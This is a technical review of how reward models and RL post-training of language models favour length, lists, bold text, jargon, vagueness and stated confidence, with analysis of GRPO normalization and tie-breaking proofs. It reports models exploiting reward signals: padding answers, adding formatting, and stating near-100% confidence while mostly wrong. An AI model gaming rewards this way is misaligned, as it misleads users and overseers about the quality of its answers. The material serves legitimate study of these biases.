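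In the most direct experimental test, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) trained language model agents on simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, where success earned 10 points and failure none. The agents also received a small reward when their predictions of what they would observe next became more accurate. Early in training, all four attempts in a group often failed, which left the prediction reward as the main difference between them. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for this reward. In all three runs, the success rate collapsed to 1% or less, and the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 despite the tenfold range of coefficients. These advantages exceed 2.6 because the code normalized over every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values at a time. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to that of agents trained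 without the prediction reward.

This is good evidence that the division, rather than the size of the extra reward, caused the collapse. It doesn't mean that every small reward term is dangerous under GRPO. In every collapse that Wang observed, the extra reward kept varying within groups and the agents could learn to exploit it, but those two conditions together didn't always produce a collapse.

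Reward models produce real-valued scores, so exact ties are rare, but near-ties have a similar effect. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that groups with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 can get similar advantages after division by the group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that the division also enlarges random differences between nearly equal answers. A small bonus therefore stands out less among noisy scores than it does in an exact tie. Both papers report better results without the division when rewards were real-valued.

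Whether a run is vulnerable thus depends on details of its training code. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three popular methods by how they treat the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) similarly filters out groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward. These filters help only if they use the task reward alone. If a filter checks whether the total rewards are identical, a bonus for a single answer is enough to keep the group in training.

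### The tie-breaker proposition

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a more general result about ties that doesn't depend on GRPO. Suppose two possible next tokens, a₁ and a₂, are both optimal at some point in a text under a reward function R₀. Then for any ε > 0, however small, some reward function that stays within ε of R₀ everywhere makes a₂ strictly better than a₁.

The proof starts with the value of each token, which is the total reward the model can expect if it writes that token and continues optimally. Xu adds a small amount to the value of a₂ and nothing to the values of the other optimal tokens, then finds a reward function that produces these values. The rewards change by at most 1 + γ times the added amount, where γ < 1 is the discount factor on later rewards. Adding ε/(1+γ) to the value of a₂ therefore keeps the change in rewards within ε.

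A policy that always picks the best token must now pick a₂. If it previously chose between the two tokens at random, its probability of picking a₂ jumps from 50% to 100%, whether ε is 0.1 or one billionth. Xu uses this to explain why a small bonus for a format such as JSON could make a model switch to it abruptly.

The result is correct, but it applies to less of RLHF than the title suggests, because it concerns policies that maximize reward exactly, with nothing else in the objective. Xu also proves that adding a bonus for randomness (entropy regularization) removes the cliff, since small changes in reward then cause only proportionally small changes in the optimal policy. A KL penalty has the same effect. With two equally likely answers and a β of 0.04, a bonus of 0.001 raises the favored answer from 50% to 50.6%. Xu describes the KL penalty as itself a tie-breaker, because it selects the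 policy closest to the base policy among policies with equal reward.

The tie also has to be exact. If a₁ is worth 0.02 more than a₂, adding 0.01 to a₂ leaves a₁ the best choice. Learned reward models rarely score two answers identically, and an accidental difference of 0.02 is plausible. A deliberate bonus would have to be larger than any accidental difference favoring the other answer.

The evidence from training is weaker than the proof. Xu trained two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model with three reward models each, and made what the paper calls a slight modification to the safety reward model in one version. The two versions performed quite differently on several safety and human-values benchmarks. Xu doesn't report the size of the modification, and with one run per version, some of the difference may be run-to-run variation, which the paper describes as common. Xu also cites an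 experiment in which a penalty of 0.0003 points per token taught models to match a requested length, but the penalty accumulates, so an answer 1,000 tokens off target would lose 0.3 points.

### Reusing rewarded outputs as training data

The effect of a small bonus can also build up over several rounds of training. Developers often fine-tune a new model on answers from an earlier one. If the earlier model's training rewarded a behavior, those answers show it more often, and the new model already produces it more often when its own reward training begins.

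A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because in the new run it penalizes distance from the new base policy. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.1 at a β of 0.04 raised product recommendations from 5% to 39%. If a new model reproduced that 39% rate and went through the same reward training, it would reach 89%. A bonus of 0.01 adds only 0.25 to the log-odds in each round, but 20 rounds would add 5, as much as 500 steps of mirror descent without a penalty.

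Other training data can dilute the effect. If only a tenth of the new examples came from the earlier model and the rest contained recommendations 5% of the time, the second round would start at about 8%. But developers who keep only the highest-scoring answers as examples reinforce the behavior further. A loop like this partly explains some ChatGPT models' frequent mentions of goblins.

### Behaviors too rare to be rewarded

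All of these mechanisms require the model to produce the behavior at least occasionally during training. A run of 500 steps with 1,024 answers per step produces 512,000 answers. If a behavior appears in one answer in a million, the expected number of occurrences is about 0.5, and there is a 60% chance that it never appears. If it never appears, a bonus of 100 has no more effect than one of 0.01. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the expected number is about five, and the chance of no occurrences falls below 1%.

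With a noisy task reward, the minimum practical base rate is much higher. By the earlier formula, a bonus of 0.01 reaches one standard error within 512,000 answers only if the behavior's base rate is at least about 0.5%. Tied groups are an exception because a single occurrence gets the full advantage of 2.6, but a few such updates may not be enough to make a very rare behavior common.

The limit depends on how often the behavior appears during training, which can differ from how often it appears in ordinary use. Training on related behaviors may make it more common before it receives any bonus itself. Someone trying to plant a behavior could also fine-tune the model on a few examples first. Experiments with planted behaviors have varied the base rate directly.

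## Length, the best-measured case

Training can only reward behavior that the model produces. Every answer has a length, and a model's answers to the same question nearly always differ in length, so training always has longer and shorter answers to compare. Length is also easy to count, so researchers can compare it before and after training.

### Longer outputs as a side effect

Stiennon and colleagues had to correct for longer summaries in 2020, and the lengthening occurred on news articles as well as Reddit posts. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model's news summaries averaged 127 characters before reward training and 175 after it. The extra length wasn't all padding. When people rated the trained model's news summaries on a seven-point scale, scores rose by 0.87 points for each additional 100 characters. On the Reddit posts, differences in length explained about a third of the trained model's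 advantage over the version without reward training.

The reward model also had a length bias, undervaluing improvements that shortened a summary. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries. When the improved version was longer, the 6.7B reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time, and a separate group of people did so 88.6% of the time. When it was shorter, people preferred it 76.2% of the time and the reward model only 66.0%. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 76.4% and 62.6% for the shorter versions.)

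On ordinary pairs the bias was harder to see. When both summaries came from the 6.7B supervised model, labelers picked the longer one 56.9% of the time and the 6.7B reward model did so 60.3% of the time. When both came from a 1.3B model, the figures were 54.4% and 54.3%. These percentages can be compared directly, unlike most labels and reward scores, and they indicate that the reward model exaggerated the labelers' bias only mildly, if at all.

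Instructions to raters can favor length without mentioning it. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. OpenAI asked raters to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported information, then whether it answered the core question, then whether it offered additional helpful information, and last, except in extreme cases, whether it included irrelevant information. Raters also scored qualities such as coherence separately, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on their overall verdicts. The paper's main results are preference rates and truthfulness scores rather than lengths.

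*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a project that tried to remove labelers' preference for longer summaries. Labelers treated each summary's length as a budget and judged how well the summary used it. Length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality. This suggests that the usual preference for length depends partly on the instructions raters receive, although the project also capped summaries at between 128 and 384 tokens, which limited how much their lengths could differ.

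Several later papers reported longer outputs after RLHF too. According to Singhal and colleagues, they largely dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO.

### Three datasets, three amounts of growth

Singhal and colleagues applied the same PPO procedure to Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, using three datasets labeled in different ways. People labeled the WebGPT comparisons. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, labeled by number of upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, labeled without human judgments. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them after being instructed, for example, to be unhelpful, and the instructions determined the label.

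| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs whose preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward on the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Growth in tokens | 130 | 54 | 35 |
| Growth in percent | 130% | 27% | 59% |

A larger length imbalance in the labels doesn't predict more growth in length. Measured in tokens, growth was smaller wherever the imbalance was larger.

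The reward correlations match the growth in length better. WebGPT has the highest correlation, followed by RLCD and then Stack, and percentage growth follows the same order. The order differs when growth is measured in tokens, because Stack's answers grew by more tokens than RLCD's.

There is some reason to prefer the percentages. By the weak form of the covariance theorem, the shift in length is roughly the covariance of length and reward divided by β. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation of length therefore gives

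shift in length, in standard deviations ≈ correlation × (standard deviation of reward) / β

If β is the same across datasets and the rewards vary about equally, length should shift by the most standard deviations on the dataset where its correlation with reward is highest. Percentage growth in length is a fair substitute for this measure if the standard deviation of length is roughly proportional to its mean.

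The formula is much less useful for predicting the size of the growth. If WebGPT's rewards had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on each prompt, its answers should have grown by 0.72 × 0.5 / 0.04, or 9 standard deviations of length. If one standard deviation of length were 50 tokens, that would be 450 tokens, but the answers grew by only 130.

With only three datasets, the two orders would also match by chance one time in six, even if the correlations had nothing to do with the growth. And Stack's answers had little room to grow. They averaged 203 tokens before PPO, and Singhal and colleagues cut off test answers at 256. The average of 257 after training is essentially at that limit, so without the cutoff the answers would have grown by at least 27%.

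WebGPT's average of 230 tokens is also close to the limit, even though answers on this dataset couldn't exceed 156 tokens during training. The trained model therefore wrote answers much longer than any that had been rewarded. Apparently it had learned to delay ending an answer rather than to produce answers of a particular length.

Tripling the KL coefficient β sharply reduced length growth on WebGPT but had almost no effect on the other two datasets. Stack's answers averaged 250 tokens instead of 257, which the length limit could explain. RLCD's averaged 97 instead of 94, even though they were well below any limit and the gain in reward fell by about a third. With one run for each setting, this small increase may be noise, but the large reduction that the formula predicts did not appear.

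Singhal and colleagues trained a fourth reward model on comparisons from the AI company Anthropic in which raters had picked the less harmful answer. Short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless, and the correlation between length and reward was about −0.3. Training with PPO against this reward model didn't lengthen the answers. This suggests that PPO doesn't always lengthen answers whatever the reward, though the result comes from a brief appendix experiment, and the outputs eventually became strange in other ways.

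### How much of the reward came from length

An answer can earn more reward by being longer or by being better at the same length. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from the base and trained policies by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the base policy's average reward from the trained policy's. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, to get the gain in reward at equal length.

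Suppose that answers of about 100 tokens score 0 and answers of about 200 tokens score 0.8, whichever policy wrote them. If the base policy writes mostly short answers and the trained policy mostly long ones, the average reward will rise by almost 0.8, but the gain at equal length will be zero.

The actual results varied widely:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
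| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, the trained policy's answers scored hardly any higher than the base policy's answers of the same length. Stack had the largest share of gain from sources other than length, probably in part because its answers couldn't get much longer. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that scores on technical questions may depend more on features besides length.

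The method needs buckets that contain answers from both policies, and WebGPT and Stack had few of these because PPO had changed the lengths so much. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the runs with triple the KL coefficient, where the lengths overlapped more. The share of the gain not due to length was 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. WebGPT's share rose mainly because its total gain was much smaller. Its gain at equal length was still only 0.03 out of 0.20.

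"Due to length" here includes everything that changes with length. If a longer answer scores higher because it includes another relevant fact, the gain still counts as due to length. The buckets also mix answers to different questions, and the questions that drew long answers from the base policy may differ from the rest. So the 2% for WebGPT doesn't mean that the other 98% of the gain came from padding.

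In two of the paper's examples, PPO made the answer longer, but it improved one and mostly padded the other. One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The base policy wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups, with no explanation. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then went through the other options. Another question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The base policy answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the answer had seven sentences, including one on medical conditions and a conclusion that the matter is mostly one of "choice and comfort".

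### From a weak label pattern to a strong correlation

WebGPT's labels lean 5.7 points toward longer answers, and its reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with length. These figures have different units, so the correlation can be high even if length changes the score very little. A reward model that used only length could have a correlation of 1 even if the longer answer won only 51% of the time, because length would explain all of the tiny differences in score.

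The correlation is therefore high when the reward model has learned little apart from length. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other explains. By this rough measure, length explained about half of the variation in scores between responses to the same prompt for WebGPT, 45% for RLCD and 30% for Stack.

WebGPT's reward model agreed with the label on 61.5% of test pairs. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right about 55.7% of the time, so the model was only about 6 percentage points more accurate than that rule. The difference was about 10 points for Stack and 17 for RLCD. RLCD's reward model had learned the most besides length, but its scores still had a correlation of 0.67 with length, so a shortage of other signals can't fully explain the correlation.

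Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs of answers during reward model training to see how the bias arises. They trained each reward model for five passes through the data and, after every pass except the first, recorded the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A large positive difference means the reward model confidently ranked the pair correctly, and a large negative one means it confidently ranked the pair incorrectly.

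For most pairs, the average difference stayed close to zero, which means the reward models learned little from them. Among the exceptions, the preferred answer was usually the longer one when a reward model was confidently right and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong. The share of pairs with a longer preferred answer rose steadily with the model's confidence in the preferred answer, most cleanly on WebGPT.

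Singhal and colleagues conclude that the reward models did poorly on most of the data and may have relied too much on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer won. This would explain how a weak pattern in the labels can dominate the scores. When the reasons for a preference are subtle and vary from pair to pair, the model may fail to find a rule that covers them, whereas length is a simple feature and the longer answer wins slightly more often than not.

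The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. Once a score depends heavily on length, it will differ most between answers of very different lengths, so confident predictions will follow length whatever caused the dependence. The reward models used for PPO also trained for only one or two passes, not five. RLCD's correlation remained high even after the researchers balanced its labels by length, so label imbalance isn't the only source of the bias.

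Singhal and colleagues tried a larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, which might have learned more of the subtle reasons, but its accuracy was only slightly higher.

### A reward for length alone

If most of the gain in reward came from length, a reward that measures only length might produce similar results. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

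reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward peaks at 1 when an answer has the target length L, and falls off for shorter or longer answers. L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

They judged the results with AlpacaFarm, a system in which OpenAI's language models choose between pairs of answers in place of human raters. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the base policy's, with the average length in tokens in parentheses.

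| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

In this evaluation, the length reward, which depends only on token count, did about as well on all three datasets as the learned reward, which came from models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. With 500 prompts per dataset, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the differences between the first two rows could easily be chance.

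AlpacaFarm's judges may well favor longer answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that bias can't account for the whole table. On WebGPT, the length reward produced answers about half as long as those from the learned reward, with nearly the same win rate. Picking the longest of eight answers produced longer ones than the length reward did, and they lost to the base policy's slightly more often than they won. RLCD shows the same pattern, with a win rate of 64% at 98 tokens and 52% at 117.

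PPO with the length reward must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty caused this. Repetitive text is unlikely under the base policy, so it incurs a large penalty. Adding description may then be the way to lengthen an answer with the smallest penalty. This fits the results on WebGPT and RLCD, where removing the penalty made the answers longer but lowered the win rate.

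However, this result doesn't fit well with the reweighting formula. A reward that depends only on length multiplies the probability of every answer of the same length by the same factor. Picking the longest of eight also selects by length alone. For a given prompt and length, both methods should therefore return the same mix of answers as the base policy. The gap between their win rates (56% and 48%) suggests that PPO changed the model in a way that the formula for the ideal optimum leaves out. For example, it may have made the model's word choices less random and so reduced careless errors, but the experiment doesn't test this.

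The experiment is strong evidence that a higher win rate doesn't require a reward model that can recognize good answers. It is much weaker evidence that the policy trained on the learned reward learned only to write longer answers. Two policies can have similar win rates for different reasons, and on WebGPT one of the policies in this experiment wrote answers about twice as long as the other's.

On WebGPT, a reward designed to increase length added 18 tokens, while a learned reward that correlated with length by accident added 130. The comparison is uneven because the deliberate reward stopped rising at 156 tokens and the learned reward had no built-in target. But it shows that a reward designed for a feature doesn't always increase that feature more than an accidental correlation does.

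### DPO and newer reward models

Length also grows without PPO or a separate reward model. When Singhal and colleagues used DPO on the same datasets, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. WebGPT's answers again grew the most, but Stack's now grew more than RLCD's in percent as well as in tokens (22% against 15%), so the order of growth no longer matches the reward correlations. This is weak counterevidence because the correlations describe reward models that DPO doesn't use, and part of the growth may come from DPO's loss function rather than the labels.

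Hu and colleagues studied how longer answers affect evaluations of DPO. They compared TÜLU 2, an open family of models, before and after DPO at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a standard test in which a language model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. The gain was smaller but didn't disappear when they chose reference answers similar in length to the answers being tested. Some of DPO's apparent benefit therefore came from longer answers.

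*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured the preference for length in newer reward models, using pairs of answers that differ mainly in wordiness. For each of 100 questions that users had put to chatbots, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to make it wordier, then rewrote the result to undo the change. GPT-4o had therefore rewritten both answers in each pair, which reduces the risk that the reward models were responding to some other trace of its rewriting.

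They tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many of the best open reward models. They also tested three commercial models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs. The test used only 100 questions, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

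Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how strongly preferences correlated with five features: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, the correlation was 0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Length was one of the two features on which the commercial judges differed most from people.

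In the older correlations, reward models may have scored long answers higher because they contained more information. This design addresses that objection by using longer versions meant to add words without adding substance, and the models still tended to score them higher. However, the rewrites may have added some information. In the paper's example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise became a wordy one that also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol.

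It is unclear whether the effect has shrunk since 2023. A 60.1% preference for wordier rewrites can't be compared with a correlation of 0.72 among ordinary answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't measure how training on those preferences changes a policy, so they have no figure to compare with the growth from 100 to 230 tokens. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones. In 2026, papers such as *LEAD* and *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* were still proposing remedies for growing answers, which suggests that the problem persists in some form. A direct test would repeat Singhal and colleagues' measurements with a current reward model, recording the correlation on each prompt and the length of answers before and after training.

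## Formatting, confidence and agreement with the user

Singhal and colleagues measured length in the labels, the reward scores and the outputs of the same training runs. For other features, the evidence usually comes from different models and datasets. Tracing a feature through training requires four measurements: how strongly the labels favored it, how strongly the reward favored it, how often the base policy showed it, and how much training changed that frequency. Researchers have published all four for lists, though not from a single experiment. For confidence and for agreement with the user, at least one is missing, or researchers have reported only its direction and not its size.

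### Lists and bold text in the reward

Raters tend to pick answers that contain lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork and found that when only one of the two answers had list formatting, raters picked it 65.5% of the time. This preference was stronger than the preference for longer answers in any of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the preferred and rejected answers in four datasets. Both people and GPT-4 favored lists, bold text, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure". GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also favored emojis and links, but people did not.

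An answer with a list may also be better organized, so figures like these don't isolate the effect of formatting. To isolate it, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a format and removed it without changing anything else, making 200 pairs for each format. A model unaffected by formatting would pick the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked it 89.5% of the time for bold text and 76% for lists, counting each tie as half a win. Five of the six open models they tested picked the bold version between 77.5% and 99% of the time, and the sixth picked it 37.5% of the time. Preferences for other formats varied more. One reward model picked bold text 95.5% of the time but the version with emojis only 15%.

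Formatting could also outweigh content. In one example, GPT-4 ranked a solution to a trigonometry problem below a slightly more rigorous one, then ranked the same solution first once it had bold text.

To find out how much biased data it takes to produce such preferences, Zhang and colleagues trained their own reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. They started with 71,600 comparisons, removed those that contained the format being tested, and then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

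| Training data for the reward model | Picks the bold version | Picks the list version |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback without formatted answers | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| The same, plus 0.7% bold pairs | 88.0% | not reported |
| The same, plus 0.7% list pairs | not reported | 77.5% |
| The same, plus 1.4% list pairs | not reported | 79.5% |
| The same, plus 0.7% bold and 1.4% list pairs | 83.0% | 80.0% |
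| UltraFeedback with nothing removed | 89.0% | 92.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 comparisons, 0.7% is about 500 pairs. Adding just 0.14% list pairs, or about 100, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%, and adding ten times as many raised it only to 79.5%. So few pairs probably sufficed because the format appeared nowhere else in the data, so nothing contradicted them. The two answers in each added pair also differed only in format, so the reward model could fit those labels only by scoring the format itself.

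The last row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, where Zhang and colleagues tested ways of removing the bias. The reward model trained on the ordinary data preferred formatting at least as consistently as the models with deliberately added pairs, so those pairs mostly restored a preference that the ordinary data would have produced anyway. This is surprising because Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback's labels than in the other datasets, but as with length, the reward model learned a consistent preference from a weak pattern in the labels.

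These percentages measure how often a reward model prefers the formatted version, but not by how many points, so one can't combine them with β to predict how much formatting a trained policy will use.

### How far formatting moved

Zhang and colleagues first tried best-of-n with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used a lot of formatting. With the reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs, the share of answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares rose with all four reward models they tested. They also rose each time the researchers trained the same model with DPO, using each of the four reward models to label its answers.

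One of the four was the reward model trained without formatted answers. It picked the list version only 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no preference, yet lists became more common. The covariance theorem allows for this because the change in list frequency depends on whether lists accompany high rewards in the answers that the base policy naturally writes. Answers with lists there may also be longer or more complete, whereas the 51% comes from pairs that differed only in the list.

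Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase partly to a bias toward bold text that remained after the filtering, since this reward model picked the bold version 57.5% of the time. This evidence is weak. With 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, and another reward model they trained without formatted answers picked the bold version 49% of the time.

To see the change more clearly, they switched to a version of Llama-3-8B that had been fine-tuned on examples but not trained with RLHF. It used lists in about a quarter of its answers and almost never used bold text.

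| Policy | Reward model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | none | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | deliberately biased | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | deliberately biased | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | deliberately biased | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| RLHFlow's public model (DPO in rounds) | no bias added | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| OpenRLHF's public model (PPO) | no bias added | 7.9% | 57.4% |

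Which format grew more depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or odds. After one round of DPO, lists had gained 18 percentage points and bold text only 4, but the odds of bold text had risen about twelvefold while the odds of lists had little more than doubled. After three rounds, the odds of bold text were about 100 times what they were at the start.

The three-round run used the same 60,000 prompts as the single-round run, split into batches of 20,000. Before each round, the current model wrote new answers and the reward model labeled them. The first round, on 20,000 prompts, produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on all 60,000, and the next two rounds added much more. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that keeps sampling its own answers exploits the reward model's biases more efficiently. However, they also replaced the reference model at each round,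 which lets a fixed preference build up from round to round, as fine-tuning on rewarded outputs does. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues included the two public models because both were trained from the same fine-tuned model with the same code and settings, but with reward models that nobody had deliberately biased. RLHFlow's model used bold text more often than any of the policies with a planted bias, and OpenRLHF's used lists more often. Their reward models were trained on larger preference datasets, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the accidental biases in that data changed formatting about as much as the deliberate ones did.

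Formatting doesn't always increase. In some other DPO runs, the use of markdown (the notation that produces lists and bold text) barely changed.

It is also debatable how much of the growth is a fault. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers as lists, the models they tested preferred the lists 89.5% of the time, and people preferred them about as often as the reward models did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features in the study. But the raters saw one question at a time, and someone who prefers a list in most individual comparisons may still not want lists in nearly every answer.

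Zhang and colleagues' policies also scored better on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-corrected win rate of the model trained with three rounds of DPO rose from 10% to 33%. But GPT-4 is the judge, and the correction doesn't cover formatting, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of the gain came from better content.

### Jargon and vagueness

Reward models and people differed much more over jargon. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, a plain sentence about how exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight is rewritten to mention "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". On such pairs, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time, mostly because the models scored the jargon higher and people preferred the plain version.

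Raters favored jargon only slightly in the training data. When one of the two answers contained it, they picked that answer 54.4% of the time, close to the 55.7% for longer answers in WebGPT. In ordinary answers, technical terms often accompany real expertise, so raters may have been choosing the expertise. The rewrites added the terms without the expertise. People's choices then correlated less with jargon than they had in the training data, but the reward models still scored it highly. This would be expected if the reward models had learned to score the jargon rather than the expertise that came with it.

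The reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, in which one answer made many general claims and the other made a few specific ones. The labels explain this less well, because the correlation between vagueness and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people liked vague answers much less than the reward models did. So a reward model can have a bias with no obvious counterpart in the labels. The preference for vague answers might come from another feature that accompanies vagueness, such as covering more topics.

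Bharadwaj and colleagues trained no policies, so their results don't show how much more jargon or vagueness would appear after RLHF. The increase would also depend on how often the base policy produces either one, which they didn't measure.

### Stated confidence

A model can express confidence in words, as in "I'm certain" or "I think", or as a number when someone asks for one.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four preference datasets, including WebGPT's comparisons and Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. They expected raters to favor expressions of certainty but found the opposite. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones. For expressions of uncertainty, the figures were 4.47% and 5.02%. In direct comparisons, raters picked uncertain texts 8% less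 often than certain ones and 9% less often than plain ones, and they picked plain texts slightly more often than certain ones. The labels therefore contained a mild bias against hedging but none toward stated certainty.

Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, that had trained on these four datasets. They asked it to score answers to questions about the capitals of countries:

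| Type of answer | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain, with no expression of confidence | 4.03 |
| Certain | 0.82 |
| Uncertain | −1.86 |

Plain answers again came first and uncertain ones last, but the differences were enormous. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 points gives the plain answer a 99.7% win rate. This preference is far stronger than the one in the labels, but the two measurements aren't equivalent. Raters compared texts that differed in many ways besides confidence, which would dilute the effect of confidence. The reward model scored fragments such as "I think it's", with no capital named, and its scores for text so unlike its training data may not mean much.

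Zhou and colleagues asked earlier and later versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 to express their confidence. As expected, the versions without RLHF hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the versions with RLHF did the reverse. None of these models was trained against the OpenAssistant reward model, so the reward scores and the behavior come from separate systems.

Without being asked to, nine chatbots from 2023 expressed confidence in only about 5% of their answers. This also fits the order of the reward scores, though the questions were multiple choice, which encourages answering with just a letter. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain answers, with no expression of confidence, nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

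Numerical confidence allows a cleaner test. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to existing answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They then used reward models to compare two copies of the same answer with different scores. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally don't contain requests for confidence scores or answers that give them. The reward models can't have learned this preference directly from the labels, so it probably came from something related, such as a dislike of hedging.

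They used PPO to train Llama-3-8B against a reward model with this bias. In one run, the prompts never asked for confidence. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. Leng and colleagues report expected calibration error, which is roughly the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Compared with the model before PPO, this error fell on four of six question sets after the run without confidence requests, and rose on five of six after the run with them. (These are the results when the model answered directly, without first reasoning step by step.)

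The mixed result hides a consistent change in confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level of stated confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Adding the two gives these estimates of average confidence:

| Question set | Before PPO | After PPO | After PPO with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 98.3% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
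| Science questions | 96.6% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Common sense | 92.6% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| Counting objects | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Professional knowledge | 91.1% | 91.2% | 99.6% |

(If the model was underconfident at some levels, its true average was lower than shown.)

Confidence rose on every question set in both runs. In the run without confidence requests, it rose by less than 2 percentage points, and accuracy often rose by more, so the calibration error fell. In the other run, the model's stated confidence ended up near 100% on almost every question set, including the mathematics problems, of which it answered only 10% correctly.

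Both runs used the same base policy and the same biased reward model. Their results probably differed because only the second run produced confidence scores that the reward bias could affect. But the requests also changed the training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward bias. The base policy's confidence also started so high that it had little room to rise. Some GRPO runs elsewhere left stated confidence unchanged.

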